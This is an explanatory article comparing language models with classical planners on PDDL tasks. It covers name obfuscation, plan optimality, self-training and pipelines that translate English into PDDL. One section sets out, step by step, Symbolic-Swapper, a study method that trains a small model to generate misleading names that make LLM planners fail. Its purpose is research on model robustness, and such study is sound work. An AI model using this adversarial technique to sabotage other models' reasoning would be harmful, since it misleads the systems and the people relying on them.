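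Each prompt contained the PDDL domain and task, a solved example from each of two other domains, and a checklist of reminders, for example that every action must be possible when it is taken. The models had one attempt per task and could not use tools. VAL checked their plans. The planners were LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which won the satisficing track of the 2023 competition. They had one processor core, 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The table shows how many of the 45 tasks in each domain the planners and two of the models solved.

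| Domain | What the plan has to do | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Restack blocks | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 | 34 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, some gluten-free | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 | 44 |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern on a floor with robots | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 |
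| Rovers | Collect samples and images with planetary rovers | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 | 16 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes to their places | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 15 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by road | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 | 30 |
| **Total** | | 204 | 227 | 234 | 205 | 245 |

Older models did much worse. GPT-3.5 solved nothing and GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks, while DeepSeek-R1 solved 157 and Gemini 3 Pro 233.

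Gemini 3.1 Pro leads because of Childsnack and Spanner, where it solved 36 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu. In the other six domains combined, it solved 156 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 181. Corrêa and colleagues observe that models do especially well where the same pattern of actions repeats. In Spanner, for instance, a model can pick up every spanner on the way to the gate, a precaution that the delete relaxation doesn't account for. Childsnack has a similar risk, because a planner can use up the gluten-free bread on children who don't need it.

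The domains where the models did poorly have less in common. Sokoban requires looking ahead, but Miconic needs no search, because the lift can always deliver passengers one at a time. All three planners solved every Miconic task. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed nine, probably because the plans were so long, although GPT-5 produced a valid Miconic plan of 1,729 actions. Size may also explain some of the models' failures in Rovers, where tasks had up to 29 rovers and LAMA's longest plan took 1,194 actions.

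Comparing the model with one planner at a time also favours the model. The highest planner scores in each domain add up to 253, so running all three planners side by side would have solved at least that many tasks. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro would raise this to at least 282, because the model and the planners are strong in different domains.

Three planners would still need only three processor cores and 24 GiB of memory. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. Corrêa and colleagues report that the planners typically finish within seconds, while the models use orders of magnitude more time and energy even when they solve as many tasks.

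Some planning researchers think direct planning is a dead end. In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) object that generating a plan in one go is neither sound nor complete, and that it often uses a lot of resources without producing better solutions on unseen problems. The objection about resource use is fair, but a validator can ensure soundness by rejecting invalid plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on newly generated tasks are also evidence against the claim about unseen problems, at least in familiar domains.

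### Replacing the names with random strings

Corrêa and colleagues also ran every task with random strings in place of the names of actions, predicates and objects. This makes no difference to the planners, but every model that had solved anything did worse.

| Model | Ordinary names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
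| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning traces for the obfuscated tasks, and some reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. This limit may have caused some of its extra failures.

The traces also show that Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified the domain despite the disguise, for example by noticing that the actions amounted to pushing things around a grid, as in Sokoban. It did this for Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never for the other four domains. Once a model has recognised a domain, it can draw on whatever it learned about that domain in training.

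The model solved seven fewer tasks in the four domains it recognised and seven fewer in the four it did not. If recognition were the main reason for the high score, it should have lost more tasks in the unrecognised domains. So it was probably doing most of the planning from the action descriptions, whether or not it recognised the domain.

A few of the results must be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with ordinary ones, and Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocksworld tasks. Meaningless names should not help, and each model had only one attempt per task. This is a reason to give little weight to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11-task lead over Scorpion Maidu on ordinary tasks, or to its three-task deficit on obfuscated ones.

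### Names chosen to cause failure

Random strings are not the worst names a model could face. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, published in November, trained a small model to invent names that make other models fail. Their system, Symbolic-Swapper, works as follows:

1. The small model, Llama 3.2 3B, first learns from sets of random words that had often led to failed plans.
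2. It then proposes several new sets of names, and a program substitutes each set into a planning task.
3. DeepSeek-V3.2 tries to solve the renamed task. A set of names earns a reward if the plan fails, and a further reward for being far in meaning from the original names.
4. Another model reads some of the failed reasoning traces and writes hints about which kinds of name cause trouble, which go into later prompts.

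A symbolic solver checked that every renamed task still had a solution. The researchers used Blocksworld tasks from PlanBench and two simple grid tasks. In Go To Object, the model has to reach a particular object, and in Unlock it has to fetch a key and open a door. All the tasks were in English rather than PDDL. The table shows the percentage of plans that were valid when the models wrote them directly.

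| Task | Model | Ordinary names | Random words | Symbolic-Swapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock | DeepSeek-R1 | 83 | 73 | 14 |
| Unlock | o4-mini | 93 | 57 | 16 |
| Go To Object | DeepSeek-R1 | 97 | 94 | 29 |
| Go To Object | o4-mini | 100 | 94 | 60 |
| Blocksworld | DeepSeek-R1 | 89 | 56 | 33 |
| Blocksworld | o4-mini | 92 | 44 | 40 |

Obadinma and Zhu's headline figure, a fall of over 70 percent, best describes the results on Unlock. The effect was smaller in Blocksworld, where the chosen names hurt o4-mini's performance hardly more than random words did.

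Giving the model a solver did not always prevent a drop in success. In a method called LLMFP, the model restates the task as an optimisation problem and writes code that a solver runs. With this method, DeepSeek-R1's success rate on Unlock fell from 98 to 3 percent. The model can still misinterpret the task when it writes the code.

When researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 what each name in the renamed Go To Object tasks really meant, it recovered most of the meanings. It planned well again once its own translations replaced the misleading names. GPT-4 had a similar problem with Mystery Blocksworld in 2024. A practical remedy may be to have the model rename everything before planning.

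These results show that misleading names can make 2025 reasoning models fail easy tasks. Obadinma and Zhu tested DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Qwen3-Next-80B and gpt-oss-120b, but not Gemini 3.1 Pro, so their results do not show that it would fail in the same way. In Corrêa and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro was far less sensitive to names than DeepSeek-R1.

Milder renaming also lowers performance. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually replaced the predicate names in Blocksworld tasks that take at most 12 actions. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5 percent with no names replaced to 40 percent with all replaced.

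### Why another study saw a collapse at 30 blocks

*Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that direct planning succeeded at most 20 percent of the time on Blocksworld tasks with 30 blocks. But Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of Corrêa and colleagues' 45 Blocksworld tasks. Those tasks had between 5 and 477 blocks, so it presumably solved many with more than 30.

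The choice of models probably explains much of the difference. Jiang and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both lighter versions of larger models, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which is not a reasoning model. Blocksworld scores vary a lot even among strong models, and GPT-5 solved only 21 of the 45 tasks.

The prompts also differed. Corrêa and colleagues gave the starting state and goal in PDDL. Jiang and colleagues gave the domain in PDDL but described the starting state and goal in English, so a model first had to work out the stacks from a long list of statements about blocks.

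Token limits can also make a large difference. Corrêa and colleagues set no limit of their own, so Gemini 3.1 Pro could write tens of thousands of tokens before answering. Debnath and colleagues allowed only 2,048 tokens, which may be one reason a third of their plans failed even with ordinary names and short solutions. A 30-block plan can take more than 100 actions, and a model that records the state after each one will need far more than 2,048 tokens.

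Jiang and colleagues overstate their results when they say these "conclusively corroborate" earlier findings that direct planning does not scale, because they did not test the models that had done best elsewhere. Their results do show that strong performance by the largest version in one model family does not carry over to the cheaper versions.

### An ability that grew little with size

Huang and colleagues tested Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and Granite 3.3 models in July 2026. The larger models were hardly better than the smaller ones at working out what can eventually be reached, which is another reason for caution.

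Huang and colleagues also tried to help the models search by running them inside a program that let the models keep files of unexplored states, visited states, dead ends and possible answers. These files resemble a classical planner's open list and record of visited states. Yet for seven of the eight models that worked with this setup, overall accuracy was no better than with ordinary written reasoning. Many of the wrong answers were incomplete lists, and the researchers suggest that keeping the files may itself have burdened the models.

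Another experiment tested whether the models had the right answer internally but did not output it. A simple classifier, trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was valid, was right 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the models' own judgments. On questions about the result of an action, the classifier reached 88 percent, so the models often held information that they did not use. On questions about landmarks and unreachable actions, it reached only about 58 percent. Better prompts are less likely to help with those questions, because there is less correct information to draw out.

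Huang and colleagues' models were far smaller than those that rival planners, and their account only partly fits Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures. A weakness in judging what is reachable would explain Gemini's trouble with Sokoban's dead ends. But Floortile also has dead ends, because robots cannot cross painted tiles, and Gemini beat all three planners there. The weakness also would not explain Gemini's nine failures in Miconic, which has no dead ends.

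### Training models on plans

Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's large improvement over GPT-4.1 to training aimed at problems that require reasoning. Other researchers have trained models, some much smaller, specifically to plan.

PlanGPT, from 2024, is a set of transformers modelled on GPT-2, one for each planning domain, trained from scratch on planning problems instead of ordinary text. Its developers generated 70,000 problems and used a planner called LPG to produce several plans for each. They gave the objects random names so that the models could not rely on the meaning of labels such as "truck1".

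In *A complementary study on PlanGPT*, Abdelkader, Fiorino and Pellier (2026) compared PlanGPT with Fast Downward on old competition tasks in seven domains. They ran Fast Downward once with A* and once with greedy search guided by FF's heuristic. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Domain | PlanGPT | Greedy search | A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Depot | 85 | 80 | 30 |
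| Driverlog | 80 | 100 | 30 |
| Floortile | 97 | 34 | 7 |
| Logistics | 43 | 100 | 71 |
| Satellite | 60 | 100 | 41 |
| Zenotravel | 90 | 100 | 61 |
| Average | 79 | 88 | 46 |

Greedy search is a fairer comparison for PlanGPT than A*, which solves the harder problem of finding a shortest plan. PlanGPT solved far more tasks than greedy search in Floortile, slightly more in Depot and as many in Blocksworld, where its plans were never longer. But it solved fewer than half as many in Logistics, and it was slower in most domains even without counting training time. Abdelkader and colleagues conclude that it is no better overall than greedy search.

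PlanGPT also needs new training for each new domain, and it accepts only a limited number of objects. A classical planner can attempt any PDDL task, so PlanGPT is an alternative to one only for a small range of problems.

Instruction tuning instead further trains a model that already understands language on instructions paired with good answers, in this case PDDL tasks with worked solutions. According to Debnath and colleagues, this improves results, but the models still do poorly on tasks that are larger than their training examples or structured differently. Plansformer, an early model of this general type, was further trained on planning problems and produced valid plans for roughly 75 to 90 percent of tasks in a domain.

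These methods need an outside source of training plans. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) had a model generate its own. They gave Qwen3 4B, a small reasoning model, 1,000 tasks in one domain. A validator discarded the failed attempts, and the model trained on the remaining reasoning traces and plans. The improved model then attempted the same tasks, and they added its new successes to the training set. When several generations of the model had solved the same task, they kept the trace with the shortest plan.

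After five rounds, the number of solved tasks had roughly tripled in Blocksworld and Sokoban and grown fivefold in Rovers. These tasks were small, with at most ten blocks, seven boxes or five rovers.

Training only on successes amounts to a simple form of reinforcement learning. The standard method, REINFORCE, changes the model's weights in proportion to

R × ∇ log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to trace y for task x, R is the reward, and ∇ marks the direction of change that raises this probability fastest. If a valid plan earns 1 and an invalid one 0, the failures drop out of the calculation. The remaining terms push the weights in the same direction as ordinary training on the valid traces.

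The researchers tested each generation on the same tasks from which its training examples came, so a later model could repeat a solution it had memorised. Memorisation cannot explain how a model solved a task for the first time, however, and later generations also found longer plans. In Blocksworld, the original model's plans mostly had up to 20 actions, while many of the fifth generation's had up to 35. The reasoning traces did not become significantly longer, so the improvement did not come from writing more.

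Planning is well suited to this kind of training because the validator only has to check whether a plan works, and PDDL tasks are easy to generate in any number. For the same reasons, a company could raise its model's scores on known domains without making it equally good at unfamiliar ones.

### What is known about newer models

No published PDDL test appears to cover GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, so the figures above describe older models. The closest evidence comes from *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling, October 2026), which tested seven models on four-by-four sliding-tile puzzles, some with one to three blocked squares. The models had to give the whole solution in a single answer, without tools or feedback. The main set had 320 boards with shortest solutions of 10 to 40 moves, and each model tried every board three times.

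| Model | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Astra, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5.5 | 100 each |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56 |

The top three models also solved every puzzle in another set that requires at least 50 or 60 moves, though seldom in the fewest moves. Eleven months earlier, GPT-5-Thinking had solved 8 percent of the smaller three-by-three puzzles with plain instructions. When the weaker models failed, they mostly made legal moves but ended in the wrong position. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, produced 142 such plans and 16 with an illegal move.

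The two studies used different kinds of board, so some of this progress may be due to easier puzzles. Cheng and Ling needed to know the shortest solution to each puzzle, so they chose boards that can be solved by bringing one tile closer to its place with every move. Many sliding puzzles require moving a tile away from its place to let another pass. The perfect scores show that the newest models can carry out long plans without an error, but they are weaker evidence of how well these models find plans that require such moves.

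## Are the plans that models write the shortest possible?

Most tests so far accept any valid plan, however long. A few researchers have also compared the length of models' plans with that of the shortest possible plan.

*On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, September 2024) scored validity and optimality separately. In Blocksworld, all of o1-preview's plans were valid and all but one were the shortest possible. In Grippers, where robots carry objects between rooms, 90 percent of its plans were valid and 70 percent were optimal, while 70 percent of GPT-4's plans were valid and 20 percent were optimal. So o1-preview improved on GPT-4 more in optimality than in validity. These percentages are rough because the samples were tiny and the researchers scored optimality in only a few domains.

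### Google DeepMind's block towers

The most detailed study appeared in April 2026. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, gave Gemini 3 Pro large Blocksworld tasks. Most of them require building one new tower out of target blocks that start in other towers, usually under other blocks. There were four sets:

- High Towers has 12 towers and one target block, with towers from about 8 to 1,000 blocks high.
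- Harvest has one target in every tower, with 4 to 207 towers of five to eight blocks.
- Interleaved Harvest has two targets in every tower, with up to 100 towers.
- Grand Challenge increases the number of towers, their height and the number of targets together.

The prompt contained the PDDL domain, the task and one solved example with an optimal plan. The researchers asked for a correct plan, not specifically for a shortest one. For comparison, they ran LAMA and A* with LM-Cut, giving each planner 60 seconds per task.

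If no tower holds more than one target, the length of the shortest plan is

C = Σ 2 × depth(b) + 2 × (number of targets − 1),

where depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of target b, and the sum runs over all targets. Each block on top of a target has to move to the table, which takes two actions. The lowest target of the new tower stays where it is, and each of the others takes two actions to move into place.

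The smallest Grand Challenge task has 50 blocks in six towers, and the goal is to put b3 on b16. Seven blocks are on top of b3 and three are on top of b16, so the shortest plan has

2 × 7 + 2 × 3 + 2 × (2 − 1) = 22 actions.

Gemini 3 Pro found a 22-action plan, which is the shortest possible because b3 and the ten blocks in the way must all move, and each move takes two actions. Putting every block on the table first, as Corrêa and colleagues often saw Gemini 3.1 Pro do, would take 90 actions.

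(The formula gives only even numbers, but the optimal lengths in High Towers are all odd. The goal there is probably just to hold the target, which takes one action after clearing it.)

The hard part for a model is working out which blocks are in the way, because the PDDL file lists the facts in scrambled order. Bohnet and colleagues compare this problem to Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-star graph. The table is the starting point, each tower is an arm, and the model has to find the arm that contains the target. In a summary of its reasoning on the 50-block task, Gemini starts from the fact that b34 is on b3 and then lists all seven blocks above b3.

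When Gemini succeeded, it used about 47 reasoning tokens per action of the optimal plan, whatever the size of the task. Bohnet and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was following a procedure step by step. A search through many alternatives would probably have needed more tokens per action as the tasks grew.

### Near-perfect precision or 21 percent?

Bohnet and colleagues say in summary that models track the theoretical optimum "with near-perfect precision", but they also report that Gemini solved only 21 percent of Harvest tasks optimally. The detailed results in their appendix explain the difference.

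| Task set | Tasks | Gemini 3 Pro, valid | Gemini 3 Pro, optimal | LAMA, valid | LAMA, optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Towers | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| Grand Challenge | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| Harvest | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Interleaved Harvest | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The 21 percent is nine of all 43 Harvest tasks, including those for which Gemini found no valid plan. "Near-perfect" fairly describes only the valid plans in High Towers and Grand Challenge, all 29 of which were as short as possible. In Harvest, five of the 14 valid plans were longer than necessary, one by two actions and another by 188. Across all four sets, Gemini wrote valid plans for 35 percent of the tasks and the shortest possible plans for 25 percent.

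Many of the invalid plans were close to correct. The appendix lists 20 failed plans for High Towers, and ten of them have the optimal number of actions. In those, Gemini probably had the right method but made a slip, such as naming the wrong block. Other plans were far from correct, such as a 16-action plan for a Harvest task that needs 1,614 actions.

### Two target blocks in each tower

When each tower has one target, a planner can clear each tower independently. In Interleaved Harvest, one target lies above another in the same tower, so the order matters more. A shortest plan moves nearly all the upper targets straight from the old towers onto the new one. Each upper target that goes to the table first adds two actions to the plan.

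Gemini found a shortest plan for only five of these 50 tasks. Its other 13 valid plans were 20 to 46 percent longer than the shortest possible, and most were within the range of about 25 to 35 percent that Bohnet and colleagues report. They also put the share of tasks solved at about 58 percent, the same as in ordinary Harvest, but their appendix gives 36 percent for Interleaved Harvest and 33 percent for Harvest.

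Bohnet and colleagues suggest that Gemini uses an efficient strategy for independent towers and a less efficient one when the towers interact. But it didn't always switch to the less efficient strategy, since two of its five shortest plans were for tasks with 28 and 72 towers.

LAMA also found the shortest possible plan for five tasks in this set. With eight and ten towers, its plans were optimal, while Gemini's had 26 actions too many. With 12 towers, LAMA's plan had 260 actions and Gemini's had 182, when 152 were enough. LAMA found no plans within a minute for tasks with 22 or more towers.

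### The same tasks as abstract graphs

To test whether Gemini relied on what it knew about blocks, the researchers took the tasks with one target per tower and rewrote them as graph puzzles. Each block becomes a numbered node, the table becomes a root node, and the hand becomes a "transfer node" with room for one other node. The four Blocksworld actions become operations that detach or attach a node with nothing hanging from it. The two versions have the same structure, so their shortest plans have the same length.

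Gemini did about as well on the graphs. It solved 14 High Towers tasks and 14 Grand Challenge tasks, and every plan was the shortest possible. In Harvest, 13 plans were valid but only five were optimal, and many of the other eight were just two actions too long.

The results show that the model didn't need words like "stack" and "table". Bohnet and colleagues conclude that it was reasoning about the structure itself, but it may still have recognised Blocksworld, as Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently did in Corrêa and colleagues' obfuscated tasks.

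Gemini often solved different tasks in the two versions. In the graph version, it solved the largest Grand Challenge task, which needs 1,284 actions, but failed on the smallest. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that Gemini may reason in partly different ways in the two versions. A simpler explanation is that chance partly determines whether Gemini makes a mistake on a long task.

### How fair was the comparison with planners?

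Gemini solved far more tasks than either planner, but 60 seconds is a short limit. With 30 minutes, LAMA solved 28 of Corrêa and colleagues' 45 Blocksworld tasks. A short limit can also make LAMA's plans longer, because LAMA has less time to improve on its first plan.

Some of LAMA's failures may have come from grounding, which lists every possible action before the search starts, rather than from the search itself. LAMA failed on a High Towers task with 12 towers of about 50 blocks, although the shortest plan has only 69 actions. With roughly 600 blocks, the task has about 720,000 possible actions, so grounding may have taken up much of the minute.

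A* with LM-Cut solved only one task, which needed five actions. The delete relaxation gives it poor guidance here. In the 22-action example, a relaxed plan needs only 12 actions, because the hand can lift all ten blocks without putting any down. LM-Cut's estimate is never higher than 12 in this case, so A* has to rule out a very large number of states that look much closer to the goal than they are.

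A short program written for these tasks would beat all three. For the sets with one target per tower, it only has to move the blocks above each target to the table and then build the new tower from the bottom up. This always gives a shortest plan. By 1995, Slaney and Thiébaux had programs that could find near-optimal plans for ten thousand blocks in under a second.

Gemini found the efficient method without anyone programming it in, while the general-purpose planners did not find it. But these tasks avoid the deadlocks that make shortest Blocksworld plans hard to find in general. Gupta and Nau proved that without deadlocks, a simple method finds an optimal plan in time at most proportional to the cube of the problem's size. Under their definition, a deadlock requires one goal block to start above another goal block, which cannot happen when each tower has only one target. The results therefore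 show that Gemini can often carry out an efficient procedure over hundreds of actions. They provide little evidence about whether it can find the fewest detours when many deadlocks overlap.

### Writing a shortest plan and proving it shortest

Gemini's 22-action plan is optimal, but this can't be proved from the plan alone. The time a validator needs to check that a plan works is proportional to the plan's length, but confirming that the plan is optimal requires ruling out every shorter plan.

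Gupta and Nau proved that deciding whether a Blocksworld task has a plan of at most a given length is NP-complete. A plan within that length is itself a short, easily checked proof that one exists. Nobody knows a kind of proof that is always short for showing that no such plan exists, and most complexity theorists doubt that there is one.

When A* finishes with an admissible heuristic, it has ruled out every cheaper plan, but anyone who relies on the result has to trust that the program has no bugs. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, describe how a planner can produce evidence that others can check. Along with a plan of cost B, the planner outputs a certificate. This states a condition on pairs of a state and the cost spent to reach it, and proves three things:

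1. The condition holds for the starting state at a cost of zero.
2. If it holds before an action, it also holds afterwards, with the action's cost added.
3. It does not hold for any goal state at a cost below B.

The condition therefore holds at every point of every possible plan, so no plan can reach the goal for less than B. The planner writes the proofs as inequalities over variables that can be 0 or 1, which an existing proof checker can verify. Dold and colleagues show how A* can produce these proofs with modest extra work for two kinds of heuristic, neither of which is LM-Cut. They describe certifying that plans are optimal as "still in its infancy", whereas checking that plans are valid is routine.

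The same kind of certificate would work for a plan written by a language model, because it depends only on the task and the plan's cost. But a planner would still have to do most of the search, because even when given an optimal plan, A* normally has to expand every state whose f is lower than that plan's cost before it can rule out a cheaper one. Corrêa and colleagues know of no method that guarantees optimal plans when a model writes them without a solver.

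### Results in other domains

To score optimality, researchers must first know the length of the shortest plan. Outside special cases like the DeepMind towers, this normally limits them to tasks that a program can solve optimally. Even small tests can run into this limit. *GenePlan* (2026) reports that in many of its domains, Fast Downward failed to find an optimal plan within 30 minutes.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) used breadth-first search to find the length of the shortest plan for each of 40 solvable tasks in five domains, including hospital bed management and assigning internet traffic to servers. It tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each, none of them reasoning models. When the models wrote whole plans in advance, 83 percent of the valid plans were as short as possible.

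That is a high share for old models, but only 38 percent of their plans were valid, so about 32 percent of attempts gave a shortest plan. Most failed plans contained an impossible action. The valid plans probably came mostly from the easier tasks, where there are fewer ways to waste actions.

Models without reasoning traces could also write plans much longer than necessary. In the workflow tasks of *Scaling LLM Planning* (2025), no optimal plan had more than eight steps, but models wrote plans of up to 32. However, fewer than 1 percent of plans had more than ten steps.

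In *LexiCon*, Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues (2025) asked models for optimal plans and added constraints that block the obvious route. In one task, an agent has to reach a red ball, which takes four actions without constraints. The constrained version requires the agent to keep a green door locked, visit a particular room and then get a purple box into another room, so the shortest plan takes 14 actions. OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 all gave invalid plans. o3 and Claude tried actions that were impossible at that point, and R1 ignored the box. In all five domains, models, including GPT-5, did worse as the number of constraints grew.

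In at least one domain, even the newest models often fail to find the shortest plan. The three that solved all of Cheng and Ling's longest sliding puzzles rarely used the fewest moves.

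## How does a language model hand a problem to a planner?

In translate-and-solve, the language model writes a formal description of the problem and a solver finds the plan. Collins, Wong and colleagues built an early version, called parse-and-solve, in *Structured, flexible, and robust* (2022). Codex translated English descriptions of a stacking problem into PDDL, and a symbolic planner searched for a plan. For comparison, another language model, GPT-Neo, wrote plans directly.

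The easiest goals involved one common household object, and the harder versions added one or four unusual ones. Parse-and-solve did better than GPT-Neo at every level, and GPT-Neo solved none of the hardest problems. But parse-and-solve also did worse as the goals included more objects, and Collins and colleagues suggest that the translation may have been the cause. The two systems used different language models, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference came from the planner.

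### LLM+P, step by step

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, applied the idea to GPT-4 and seven planning domains. Suppose someone has a red block on the table, with a blue, a green and a yellow block stacked on it in that order, and asks for a new order from the bottom up: red, green, yellow, blue. LLM+P would handle the request like this:

1. Before any request arrives, a person writes the Blocksworld domain file.
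2. The prompt combines the request with one worked example, which is another Blocksworld problem in English together with its PDDL task file.
3. GPT-4 writes the task file for the new request.
4. Fast Downward reads both files and searches for a plan.
5. GPT-4 translates the plan back into English. A robot could carry out the actions directly instead.

In step 3, the main part of the file should look like this:

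```
(:objects red blue green yellow)
(:init (on-table red) (on blue red) (on green blue)
       (on yellow green) (clear yellow) (arm-empty))
(:goal (and (on green red) (on yellow green)
            (on blue yellow)))
```

The request does not mention the hand, and it only implies that nothing is on the yellow block. The worked example shows GPT-4 that the file needs both facts, and shows the names used for them in the domain file. The shortest plan has 12 actions, which put the yellow, green and blue blocks on the table one after another, then stack green on red, yellow on green and blue on yellow.

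Without the worked example, LLM+P solved no problems in any domain. In one such attempt, GPT-4 wrote "empty" where the domain file has "arm-empty", and omitted the fact that the bottom block was on the table. The wrong name is less surprising than the omission, because the prompt did not include the domain file and GPT-4 had to guess the names.

The table shows results for the September 2023 version of GPT-4, with a worked example in the prompt. Each domain had 20 tasks. The main figure is the percentage of tasks solved with an optimal plan. The percentage solved with any valid plan is in brackets where it differs.

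| Domain | GPT-4 alone | LLM+P |
|---|---|---|
| Barman (mix cocktails) | 0 | 20 (100) |
| Blocksworld | 15 (30) | 90 |
| Floortile | 0 | 0 |
| Grippers | 35 (50) | 95 (100) |
| Storage (move crates with hoists) | 0 (25) | 85 |
| Termes (build structures from blocks) | 0 | 20 |
| Tyreworld (change flat tyres) | 15 | 10 (90) |

LLM+P found valid plans for 97 of the 140 tasks, and GPT-4 alone for 24. Liu and colleagues write that LLM+P produced an optimal plan for most problems, but by their own figures it did so for only 64 tasks, or 46 percent. In Barman and Tyreworld, the translations were nearly always good enough, but the search for an optimal plan ran out of time after 200 seconds. In Floortile, GPT-4's files left out connections between tiles, which made the tasks unsolvable.

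LLM+P also ran on a home robot that had to take a mustard bottle from the coffee table to the pantry and throw away a soup can from a side table. In GPT-4's own plan, the robot delivered the bottle first and then went back for the can, at a cost of 31. Fast Downward found a plan with a cost of 22. The side table and the bin were both on the way to the pantry, so the robot put the bottle down, threw away the can and picked the bottle up again.

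### Writing the domain as well

Writing the domain by hand is reasonable when many requests involve the same actions. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) had six models translate goals that video-game testers had written informally. All six got more than 92 percent right, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 96 percent. But someone who knows PDDL has to write the file for each new domain first.

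In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), a person describes each action briefly in English, and GPT-4 writes its preconditions and effects in PDDL, one action at a time. GPT-4 creates predicates as it needs them and can reuse them in later actions. It then goes through all the actions again, because a predicate created late may matter to an earlier action. For example, GPT-4 may not create a predicate for whether a cupboard is closed until it writes the action for opening one.

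GPT-4 wrote 41 actions in three domains, and graduate students who knew PDDL found 59 errors in them. Only three were syntax errors. The rest were errors of content, such as a pick-up action that did not require the top of the object to be clear. People explained these errors in plain English, and GPT-4 corrected them all after 59 messages. GPT-3.5 made more than 350 errors and could not correct them all.

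With the corrected domains, Fast Downward solved 95 percent of the household-robot tasks and all the Logistics tasks, while GPT-4 alone solved 15 percent of the household-robot tasks and none of the Logistics tasks. Correcting a domain took some effort, but people had to do it only once per domain instead of checking every plan.

A planner uses only the information in its input files. In the household domain, its plans sometimes included odd actions that no rule forbade, such as putting a knife on a toaster. GPT-4's own plans rarely included such actions. Some instructions also required actions to be done in an order that the domain's predicates could not express. GPT-4's plans always followed that order, even when they failed for other reasons.

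*NL2Plan* (Gestrin, Kuhlmann and Seipp, 2024) removed the need for a list of actions. From a few sentences of English, GPT-4 identifies the types of object, such as trucks and planes, and arranges them in a hierarchy. It then decides which actions exist, writes each one in PDDL and writes the task file, and a planner searches for a plan. NL2Plan solved 10 of 15 tasks, while GPT-4 alone solved two. In two of NL2Plan's five failures, the planner reported that it had found no plan, whereas GPT-4 alone always returned a plan, even when the plan was wrong.

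NL2Plan was not fully automatic, because in two domains the researchers added the actions and facts that the harder tasks required. It used about 100,000 tokens for a new domain and task, compared with 630 for GPT-4 alone. Reusing an existing domain for another task reduces token use to about a seventh.

Most of these systems write a domain in pieces, and a 2026 workshop paper supports that choice. Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu, in *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, compared methods on about 100 domains with nine models. When the models wrote a whole domain at once, 32 percent of the files passed an automatic check for errors such as bad syntax and undeclared predicates. Writing one action at a time raised this to 65 percent. After up to three rounds of corrections, the figures rose to 87 and 93 percent respectively, so the method matters less when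 a model can fix its mistakes. Preconditions were harder to get right than effects. Tantakoun and colleagues think this is because descriptions of an action tend to state what it does but only imply what it requires.

By August 2026, a fixed pipeline could do worse than having the model write plans directly. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth et al., 2026) tested several methods with DeepSeek V4 Flash on 106 tasks whose English descriptions named the actions but not their preconditions or effects. When the model wrote plans directly, 74.5 percent were valid, compared with 45.3 percent when it used the paper's adaptation of the NL2Plan pipeline. About a third of the pipeline's attempts ended without valid PDDL, partly because it could not go back and correct a badly formed action name.

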